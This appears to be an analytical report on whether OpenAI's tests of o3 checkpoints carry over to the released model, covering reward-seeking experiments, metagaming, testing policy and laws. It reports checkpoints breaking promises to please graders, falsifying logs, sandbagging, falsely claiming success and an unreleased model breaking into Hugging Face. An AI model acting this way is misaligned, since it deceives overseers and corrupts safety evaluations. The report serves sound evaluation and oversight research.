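The researchers used three coding habits and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. The parties form six pairs, and each pair needed two sets of documents, so they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint (3 × 6 × 2), 144 in all. They tested each copy on 14 kinds of programming task.

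#### Results

On average, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more strongly than the early one did, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the gap changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the late checkpoint had just become more responsive to authority. The trend was clear for short Python problems and for a test involving broken promises, but weaker and less consistent on two of the other main tests.

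A second experiment, on honesty, used the broken promises test. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it cannot complete its programming task without it. This time, one set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
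|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief as under the second. The early checkpoint's odds were about twice as high. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion hardly changed its behavior. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. A test that measured only how often the model broke promises could not have shown how heavily its honesty depended on what it had read about the grader.

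Reading the model's reasoning might not have revealed the full change either. On a separate set of tests, the early and late checkpoints had almost the same rates of reasoning openly about graders (30–32% of transcripts) and acting to satisfy them (39–42%).

#### Limits of the experiment

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly all cases, but on three of four tests it showed the version trained to please users slightly favoring the grader. They also tested a copy of gpt-oss-120b whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had taught it to cheat on programming tests. On short Python tasks, this copy's average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points for one habit, compared with 33 for the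 original model.

The main finding comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short, simple programming tasks. The measurement also requires further training, which could change the model in ways unrelated to its beliefs. Flaws in the documents might make the grader's wishes seem more convincing than leadership's, but they would affect every checkpoint, so they could not easily explain an increase from one to the next. Later checkpoints could have absorbed the documents better, or their longer reasoning could have given them more time to recall the documents. The researchers examined both possibilities and concluded that neither adequately explains the trend.

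None of the four checkpoints had gone through safety training, so the results do not show how strongly the released o3 seeks reward. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave any of them to outside testers in 2025. The results do show that more reinforcement learning can substantially change a model's motives, or at least what its behavior depends on, without anyone intending it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account for OpenAI's blog, recommends looking for reward-seeking during training and not only after deployment.

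### From the late checkpoint to the released o3

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), the other study, follows the same run through to the released model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might be grading or monitoring it when the scenario doesn't mention either.

Over the capabilities training, the share of alignment-test transcripts in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests during that period. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test.

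This appears to be a change in tendency rather than ability. The model brought up the possibility of a test much more often, but when Schoen and Nitishinskaya showed it transcripts and asked whether they came from a real situation or a test, its answers did not become significantly more accurate over the same period. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase either, because in the test with falsified reports, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

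The researchers also compared the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI deployed, on three tests:

- **Log falsification:** The model records values above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them.
- **Sandbagging:** The model answers difficult questions after learning that a high score would prevent its deployment. The misaligned action is to do badly on purpose.
- **Impossible coding task:** The model has to fix a software problem that has no solution, and may falsely claim to have succeeded.

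| Test | What the researchers measured | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log falsification | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Log falsification | Misaligned actions | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Sandbagging | Misaligned actions | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | Metagaming | 62.1% | 58.3% |

The late checkpoint falsified its logs almost every time, while the released model almost never did. Safety training is the most likely reason, though the comparison can't separate its effect from that of anything else OpenAI changed between the two. On the sandbagging test, the released model deliberately underperformed about six times as often as the checkpoint. A tester with only the late checkpoint would have greatly overestimated how often the released model falsified logs and underestimated how often it sandbagged.

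The improvement on log falsification may be smaller than it looks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the released model behaves well for the right reasons or has only learned not to write down its reasoning about being graded.

The sandbagging result shows that a model's tendencies can distort measurements of its ability, and that the risk of this error can grow between a checkpoint and the release. The effect appeared in a scenario where the model had been warned about the consequences of a high score, and it does not mean that o3 held back in OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities.

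### Why unintended traits can spread during training

OpenAI did not set out to make o3 think about its graders. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its simplest form, which assumes that each trait is passed on unchanged, the equation is

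change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

For a language model, z is 1 if the trait is present in a given attempt and 0 if not. The reproductive success w becomes the factor by which training changes the probability of that kind of attempt, and w̄ is its average. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in successful attempts, even if it does not cause the success.

Imagine that a model mentions its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, perhaps because the model mentions the grader mainly when it is being careful. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the new share is

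(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 0.23

After one round, the trait rises from 20% to 23%. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches about 61% after ten rounds. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in models trained with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used.

A developer who looked only at the rising success rate would not notice the trait. This is one way two checkpoints can score similarly on capability tests and still behave differently.

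Another, more direct explanation for reward-seeking is that more varied training makes it more likely, a hypothesis that *Physics of RL* explores with a simple mathematical model. Working out what the grader rewards can help with almost any task, whereas a trick that works on one kind of programming problem earns nothing on other tasks. In the model, even if such reasoning is very rare at first, it can dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. Nobody has shown that the variety of o3's training caused the trend that Højmark and colleagues measured.

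Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training setups and models. If the approach proves reliable, developers may be able to identify the source of an unwanted trait during training. Until now, they have relied mainly on qualitative arguments.

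### Which test results become outdated first

Scores on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge seem to change the least. DeepSeek's MMLU scores stayed between 88.8% and 91.2% across all five versions. The science questions in GPQA Diamond are closer to some of OpenAI's biology tests. The last three versions scored within 1 point of each other on that test, although R1-Zero had scored higher.

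Scores on tests of factual knowledge are not always so stable. SimpleQA fell from 30.3% to 17.8%, rose to 28.2%, fell again and ended at 30.1%. C-Eval, a test of knowledge in Chinese, rose or fell by 5 to 7 points at every step. Both scores were lowest in Dev1 and Dev3, the two versions that had just gone through supervised fine-tuning, and recovered after the reinforcement learning that followed. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming is unlikely to have taught the model many new facts, so the weaker versions probably had the knowledge already but were worse at producing it.

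Scores on open-ended tasks can change faster than scores on multiple-choice questions about the same subject. The gap in ProtocolQA scores between deep research and o3's helpful-only version may be an example, though their different training probably accounts for part of it.

There is less evidence on tool use and longer computer tasks. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, and its SWE-bench score rose by only 10 points between Dev1 and the final R1. Its Aider-Polyglot score, which benefited from added programming material, rose by 47 points. The difference suggests that test results become outdated quickly when the developer is still training the model on that kind of task. OpenAI was training o3 to use tools, so results for hacking or autonomous work may have become outdated faster than results for knowledge.

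Refusals can change completely, as a comparison of o3's launch candidates with its helpful-only version shows. No published data show how o3's refusals changed from one checkpoint to the next. Refusals are among the easiest behaviors to retest, because a developer can automatically send thousands of dangerous requests to the final model.

Results on deception and reward-seeking changed the most, and in both directions. Log falsification dropped from 95% to below 1% between the late checkpoint and the released o3, while sandbagging became more common. The broken-promise gap had already grown from 16 to 78 points during capabilities training. For these behaviors, testing even a late checkpoint is a poor substitute for testing the released model. This limits what the April system card can show about the released o3, because METR measured reward hacking on earlier checkpoints and OpenAI did not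 name the version that Apollo Research tested for scheming.

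## What the framework and later rules say about testing the released version

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to test o3 before releasing it, but OpenAI did not specify how similar the tested and released models had to be, and it allowed itself to use checkpoints and special variants. Several laws and reporting standards now touch on this problem, but none of their requirements applied to OpenAI when it released o3 in April 2025.

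### The clauses on model versions

OpenAI applies the framework to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release, such as o3
- any agentic system that substantially extends the frontier of ability, including important ones that only OpenAI uses
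- any significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable
- updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

The main requirement is that "every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations" before deployment. The results go into the Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. OpenAI does not list the tested version's name or date among the report's contents. A difference between the tested and released versions could count as such an observation, but whoever compiles the report decides whether to mention it.

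The word "model" here could mean one exact set of weights or o3 as a whole, with all its checkpoints. The best evidence for the narrower meaning is in the part on elicitation, where OpenAI says its tests should approximate what an attacker could get out of the "deployment candidate model". The target is therefore the version OpenAI intends to release, but a test of another version can be enough if it approximates that target well.

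Some tests need a version other than the released one. A model that could correctly answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions but refused 95% of them would score only 3%, yet someone with a good jailbreak could still obtain most of the answers. OpenAI therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, and notes that this may have to be a separate variant. Requiring every test to use the exact released weights would make the results less informative.

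The framework has no rule about how closely the variant must be related to the deployment candidate. OpenAI could have promised to build the variant from the candidate itself, or to repeat the tests if the candidate later changed. Without such a promise, a helpful-only model that branched off months earlier might satisfy the wording.

OpenAI also says that if a model might pose a severe risk before its release, the company will select "an appropriate checkpoint during development" for the framework to cover. This clause permits early tests on checkpoints in addition to the test required before deployment.

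#### When a change requires new tests

The rules for updates are partly circular. An update falls under the framework if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but OpenAI may not discover the increase without testing the update.

In a footnote, OpenAI says that a model it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. The footnote mentions safety measures, not tests, so OpenAI might still run the tests. It also applies only if OpenAI has already assessed the original model, so it would not have exempted o3's launch candidate from testing. It could cover a later step, such as quantizing the approved model by storing its weights at lower precision.

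### How the December 2023 version differed

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, "before, during, and after training". This included new tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough or whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for efficiency gains) more than doubled. Periodic tests of checkpoints were also part of the policy from the beginning.

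The doubling rule suits pretraining better than reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning accounted for 1% of a model's training compute and OpenAI then spent ten times as much compute on it, total training compute would rise by only 9%, even though the model might reason much better. Unless the efficiency adjustment captured that improvement, only the broader promise to catch any non-trivial change would require a new test.

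OpenAI also promised to run the same tests on versions of the model with and without safeguards. The versions without safeguards would include base models and models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse.

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI dropped the repeat tests on the safeguarded model, which it called a "flawed approach", and decided to assess each safeguard separately. This makes sense, because low scores from a model that refuses do not show that its refusals will withstand a determined attacker. But the old rule had the side benefit of requiring the full set of tests on a model that had gone through safety training and was therefore closer to the one customers would use.

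Version 2 also narrowed the promise to test fine-tuned models. It mentions fine-tuning as a test method only for models whose weights OpenAI will release, and OpenAI did not include this in its list of changes.

The table compares both versions with a separate policy that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements.

| Subject | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
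|---|---|---|---|
| Time of testing | Before, during and after training | Before deployment, and during development if a severe risk could arise by then | Before deployment; risk assessment may also happen at other times |
| Trigger for new tests | Any non-trivial change in capability, including after a doubling of effective compute | A significant change in deployment, or an unexpectedly large gain from an update | Possible lighter tests when OpenAI releases an update or suspects a change in risk |
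| Versions without safeguards | Base models and models fine-tuned for misuse | A version that almost never refuses | Not specified |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results, on a schedule set within OpenAI | Third-party tests if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants them | Optional input from outside experts |
| Duty to name the exact version tested | None | None | None |

### Whether OpenAI followed its policy for o3

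OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework a day before it released o3, so most of the testing must have taken place while the 2023 version was still in force. OpenAI made the final determination under version 2.

There is a good case that OpenAI complied with version 2 of the framework. It had to run its automated tests before deployment, and it reports running a final round of them on the launch candidates. Both versions of the framework allow tests on checkpoints. METR's evaluation of earlier checkpoints went beyond the required tests, because OpenAI promises outside evaluations only when it considers them warranted and feasible.

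The case against OpenAI depends largely on what it left out of the o3 system card. The phrase "the suite" suggests all the automated evaluations, but OpenAI does not confirm that the final round included all of them. If OpenAI ran some of them only on an intermediate checkpoint and the model then improved, those results would not have approximated the abilities of the deployment candidate.

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI also promises to publish "the scope of testing performed", though it may redact or summarize details where necessary. A reader could reasonably expect this to include the model versions tested, which OpenAI had named for o1 under the heading "Scope of testing".

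The 2023 promises are harder to reconcile with the tests OpenAI described. A helpful-only model is trained to answer everything, not to be as useful as possible for making a biological weapon. If the Financial Times was right that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older models for that purpose, the company did not keep its promise for o3. OpenAI could reply that version 2 of the framework had replaced the promise by the time of the decision. That may be a correct reading of the rules, but it also means that the company relaxed a requirement just before the release it would have applied to.

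On the public evidence, OpenAI did not break version 2 of the framework by testing intermediate checkpoints. It came close to breaking the promise about disclosure by not naming the versions it tested, and it probably fell short of the 2023 promise about fine-tuned models. A complete record of the final round of testing could still change the first conclusion.

#### How binding the policy was

OpenAI may find it difficult to break a policy that guarantees very little. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined how strongly each part of version 2 constrains the people it addresses. They called a constraint a "request" if someone can work around it and a "demand" if nobody can. They concluded that the framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and demands no tests.

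Coggins and colleagues mainly cite the power of OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides how much money and staff the work receives, and can make decisions without the group. The board can reverse those decisions, but the researchers count this as a request too.

Almost any voluntary policy would fail this test. The argument rests partly on the framework being only a PDF file, which would be equally true of a much stricter document. A company can also feel bound by its reputation or by its employees, who can report suspected violations under version 2. Still, the analysis shows that better wording has limits. Even if OpenAI added a clear rule that every test must apply to the final weights, its leadership could still decide to release a model that had not met it.

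### OpenAI's later policies

When OpenAI announced version 2 of the framework, it said it would continue to publish its Preparedness findings with each frontier model. In a later post on external testing, it wrote that it had supported independent evaluations of "early model checkpoints" since GPT-4. So after the dispute over o3, OpenAI still presented tests of early versions as a normal part of its process.

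METR, an outside evaluator, has gained better access to OpenAI's models since o3. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three later METR assessments in partnership with OpenAI, of GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported only on checkpoints of o3 that preceded the final one, but has stated that it received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement does not come from any new requirement in the Preparedness Framework.

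#### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second policy explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more specific about changes after a release. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the case for accepting the risk. One example in the framework is further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities. For its most capable models, OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the report.

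OpenAI does not have to update the report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update. Comparing the model with the last update makes it harder for small changes to add up unnoticed. If OpenAI improved a model's score by 2 percentage points a month, each change might seem unimportant, but after six months the model would score 12 points higher than the version in the report. OpenAI can also skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" under EU rules.

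OpenAI "may" also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, so they are optional. These tests could partly solve the circular problem in version 2, because a short test might show that a full one is necessary.

The new policy does much less about changes just before a launch, which are the main concern with o3. OpenAI again promises a set of automated tests before deployment but does not say how close the tested version must be to the final weights. It says it allows for safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These could cover small differences between versions, but OpenAI does not say how large they are.

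#### Astra

OpenAI applied the Preparedness Framework to Astra before releasing it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that, given tests from the previous few days and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. After more tests, OpenAI concluded by 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so.

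Tests during development can be most useful when they give a company reason for more caution and further tests, as the finding about the August version did. For that purpose, OpenAI did not have to show that the August version was identical to the released model. A finding that a model is below a threshold needs a closer link to the released version, because the company uses it to justify releasing the model without additional safeguards.

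The rules may change again. As Constantin reported, OpenAI said in August that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fit the systems it was building. The company does not appear to have published a third version yet.

### Laws and reporting standards

The EU's rules are the most detailed. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, but according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the requirements for general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2025, more than three months after o3's release. The European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers can follow the Code of Practice to meet the requirements, or show in some other way that they comply.

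Four parts of the Code bear on the tested version:

- **Timing:** The safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". This supports testing at several stages instead of only once.
- **Elicitation:** Developers must use methods that match both the abilities of likely attackers and the way they expect people to use the model, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A weak checkpoint, or one without the released model's tools, might not meet this standard.
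- **Outside evaluators:** Developers must have independent evaluators test their models, unless they cannot find a qualified one or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says this comparison rests partly on benchmark performance.
- **Updates:** The rules on risk reports and further post-training in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are part of its plan for following the Code.

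The "similarly safe" exemption resembles OpenAI's claim that its tested and released versions were "basically identical", because both use evidence about one model in place of tests of another. The exemption has the same weakness if the comparison relies too heavily on benchmarks, since models with equal scores may not pose equal risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The provision on modified versions applies to changes made after a release. A developer that changes a model between testing and first release must still publish a report because the model is new, but readers cannot tell from that requirement whether the tests came before or after the change.

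New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, three weeks after OpenAI plans to withdraw o3 from its API.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, the category in which o3 was closest to the High threshold. It sets out 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting, to give outsiders enough information to judge how good an evaluation is. The o3 card falls short of that aim on the virology troubleshooting test. OpenAI does not specify which version of o3 it tested, so a reader cannot tell how closely the result applies to the released model.

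The standard came out in August 2025, so OpenAI could not have used it for the April card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard with three companies' model reports from spring 2025.

### Ways to link the tested model to the released one

A developer could make the link between the tested checkpoint and the released model clearer without publishing the model's weights. The simplest methods mainly make the developer's claims more precise, while the stronger ones let someone else check them.

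#### Naming the versions

OpenAI could name and date every checkpoint in a system card, state which tests it ran on each, and identify the one it released. It did much of this for o1 and o3-mini, so this would take little extra work. It could also name the checkpoint from which it built any variant, such as the helpful-only model.

The names might reveal something about OpenAI's training schedule, but a code such as "checkpoint A" would mostly prevent that. Developers already share many details of their tests with selected organizations, including government institutes. According to the comparison of model reports, public reporting would let more experts suggest improvements.

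Naming the versions would let readers ask specific questions and make a false statement easier to identify if other evidence came out later. A shared name would not prove that two models are the same, because OpenAI could mislabel them by mistake or keep a name after changing the weights.

#### Repeating a fixed set of tests

OpenAI could also freeze the weights, run a fixed set of tests, and release only those weights. If it had to change the model after testing, it would repeat the tests. Most of the Preparedness evaluations are automated, so the main drawbacks would be the computing time and a possible delay.

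The company would need to decide in advance which differences matter. Suppose it repeated all eleven Preparedness evaluations and each had a 5% chance of showing a significant change when nothing had changed. If the results were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

It could correct for this by requiring stronger evidence on each test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05/11, or about 0.5%. It would then need about 1.7 times as many tasks to keep the same chance of detecting a real change of a given size. It could also repeat any test that gives an unexpected result instead of delaying the release immediately.

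A strict rule could discourage useful last-minute changes. Engineers who discovered a new jailbreak the day before a launch might hesitate to fix it if even a small correction required a week of tests. A shorter set of tests for such fixes would reduce the delay but might miss an unexpected side effect. The shorter set should at least cover refusals and deception, since results on these changed so much between versions of o3.

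Repeating the automated tests also does not replace expert red teaming. Specialists might need weeks to examine the final model, and by then the developer may want to change it again. A reasonable compromise is to let them work on a late checkpoint, then test the final weights for the weaknesses they found. They would still miss any weakness that only the final model has.

#### Publishing a fingerprint of the weights

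A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. If even one bit of the file changes, the hash will almost certainly change, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Publishing the hash of a model's weights would not reveal the weights.

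OpenAI could calculate a fingerprint of the model's weights before testing them and publish it in the system card. An auditor could later calculate the fingerprint of the weights customers are using and compare the two. A match would be very strong evidence that OpenAI released exactly the weights it tested.

A mismatch would be less informative, because saving the same weights in another file format would also change the code. Quantization would too. If OpenAI quantized the tested weights W with a procedure Q that always gives the same result, the auditor could instead check whether

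H(Q(W)) = H(released weights)

where H is the fingerprint. This would confirm that quantization was the only change, though not that it was harmless. OpenAI would still need to test the quantized model.

The main difficulty is that ordinary users have no access to the weights, so they would have to trust OpenAI, an auditor with access to its servers, or special hardware that reports which file it is running. The fingerprint also does not cover the system prompt, tools or monitoring model, which can all affect how dangerous the product is. OpenAI could publish separate fingerprints for these components, but the components change more often than the weights and would need checking more often.

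#### Giving outside assessors lasting access

An assessor who stays at a company could follow a model from its early checkpoints to release and see what changed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced pilot programs with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI, with access to training, evaluations and internal deployment under agreed limits. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of alignment after post-training, including how well those tests detect deception and reward hacking.

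Apollo is studying how models behave, and Transluce is studying the quality of the tests. Neither pilot's stated purpose is to check that OpenAI releases the version it tested. Apollo might see a final checkpoint if OpenAI finishes a model during those four months, and Transluce might find that OpenAI ran a test on the wrong version, but both pilots are temporary. A permanent check would require a right to examine the final weights before every major release.

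Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot's access appeared much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, had also criticized the testing of o1.

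OpenAI has reasons to limit access. An assessor with an employee's privileges could see commercial secrets, and every additional person with access to the weights is a security risk. Apollo negotiated a right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such an explanation would let readers know what the team could not examine, even if OpenAI kept some details confidential.

#### The case for more than a final test

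Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version would be a mistake because a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing, so a test of the final checkpoint would have come too late to prevent it. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

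A final test might also miss deception that was visible earlier. According to Apollo Research's analysis, a scheming model escapes detection only if it both acts covertly and hides its reasoning, and an earlier checkpoint may not yet be able to do both. The o3 training run somewhat supports this concern, because testing only the released model would have missed the late checkpoint's strong tendency to falsify logs.

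METR has tried another approach, assessing each company as a whole. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the assessment to be repeatable at intervals, regardless of when companies release models. Such an assessment can reveal risks from models that the public never uses, but a customer who wants to know whether a particular product is safe would still need test results for that product.

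## Whether the "below High" finding applies to the released o3

Getting from OpenAI's tests to a conclusion about the released o3 takes an argument like this:

1. The tests measured the abilities of the tested versions well.
2. Those versions fell short of the High threshold by some margin.
3. The released o3 was not more capable than the tested versions by as much as that margin.
4. Therefore, the released o3 was below High.

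OpenAI does not set out this argument in the system card. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the premises depend on one another. Suppose a single scale could express a dangerous ability, with the High threshold at T. Let m be the score of a tested version, e the ability that the test failed to bring out, and s the gain between that version and the released one. The released o3 was then below High if

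m + e + s < T, which is the same as e + s < T − m

The margin T − m has to cover both the ability the test missed and any improvement in the later version. With a margin of 15 points and a later version that is 5 points better, the conclusion holds if the test missed 5 points of ability but fails if it missed 12. Showing that the model hardly changed is therefore not enough if the tests missed too much of its ability.

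### How well the tests measured the tested versions

OpenAI warns in the card that its results are a lower bound on what the models could do. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, because the model can do at least what it did in testing. It is much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because the model may be able to do more than it did in testing, and it is even less useful for showing that a different version of the model is safe.

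"Below High" sets an upper limit on the released o3's ability, but testing a pre-release checkpoint shows only the minimum that checkpoint can do. The test results can support the finding only if the tests missed little of the checkpoint's ability and the released model was not much better.

OpenAI could fairly answer that no test can prove an upper limit, and that failing a test is still evidence if the testers tried hard enough. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If careful testers would miss the ability only 10% of the time, a failed test lowers the probability to

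(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.02

If less careful testers would miss it 60% of the time, the probability after a failed test is still about 0.13.

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says that it accounts for this uncertainty, but the o3 card does not show how large an allowance OpenAI made. The framework suggests a stricter approach for sandbagging. If OpenAI cannot overcome a model's tendency to hide its abilities, it may use "a conservative upper bound" instead of the measured score. OpenAI could have published a similar upper estimate for abilities that its ordinary tests might have missed.

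OpenAI's effort varied from test to test. It gave o3 standard tools and 16 attempts at each hacking puzzle, and reported the success rate for 12 attempts. On PaperBench, the test of replicating AI research, it reported the success rate for a single attempt. The number of attempts can change the score a great deal. With web access, deep research solved 29.6% of the professional hacking puzzles on a single attempt and 70% with 12.

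AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes OpenAI for allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks, since users can often try several times and keep the best result. It reports that Google DeepMind's score on its only test of this kind rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

METR's outside evaluation does not fill this gap. In passages quoted in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, METR says it tested o3 only with simple scaffolds and made no special effort to elicit its capabilities. It calls this a minor limitation, although three engineer-weeks of work had more than doubled a similar measurement for o1. Mowshowitz, the post's author, considers the limitation major. If the same work doubled o3's time horizon, the estimate would rise from about 90 minutes to about three hours.

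#### The missing fine-tuning tests

Steven Adler's criticism in the Financial Times report concerns the strongest form of elicitation. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler argues that developers should train special versions of a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as designing a new biological weapon, and then test those versions. He praised OpenAI as the only company that had committed to this but found limited evidence that it was doing so. According to Fortune (2025), Adler welcomed version 2 of OpenAI's framework overall but objected that it no longer required such tests.

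OpenAI's best reply is that it also tested helpful-only versions of the model, created with custom post-training, and used different prompts and scaffolds. It also kept o3's weights private, so an outside attacker could not freely retrain the model. OpenAI says in the framework that its tests should reflect the access it expects attackers to have.

This is good evidence of what an attacker could have done with o3 in April 2025. It is weaker evidence of how much ability o3 had, because helpful-only training removes refusals without giving the model practice at dangerous tasks. A version trained on such tasks might show what users could later get from the same weights with better prompts and tools.

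OpenAI ran tests of this kind a few months later, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web access, and on hacking puzzles, then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

The study shows that OpenAI could do such tests, but it does not show that the method was settled. METR (2025) reviewed the study's methodology before the release and made 17 recommendations. This gives some support to OpenAI's earlier statement that there was no agreed way to do fine-tuning.

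### How far the tested versions fell short of High

OpenAI defines its High thresholds with descriptions rather than test scores, and it did not publish its indicative thresholds for o3. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the margin below High, and even OpenAI has to judge how a score relates to the description.

Other companies also left this out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that none of the reports it examined gave specific conditions that would prove the company's conclusion about capability false. AI Lab Watch similarly argues that OpenAI doesn't explain why o3's biology scores put it below High or what scores would have changed that judgment.

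| Category | Evaluation | Published result for o3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Long-form biorisk questions | Above 20% at every stage (helpful-only) | No human score in the text |
| Biology | Virology troubleshooting | Above 40% | Average human score: 40% |
| Biology | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 43% (helpful-only, with browsing) | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54% |
| Biology | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | About 77% (launch candidate, with browsing) | 80th percentile of PhD experts: 63%; expert consensus: 80% |
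| Cybersecurity | Professional hacking puzzles | 59% | No human score in the text |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber range | Neither network solved without solver code | No human score in the text |
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI pull requests | 44% | OpenAI employees wrote the original changes |
| AI self-improvement | PaperBench | 18% | o1: 23% |

(The 77% is Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart. It falls within the range of 70–80% that OpenAI's text implies.)

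#### Biology

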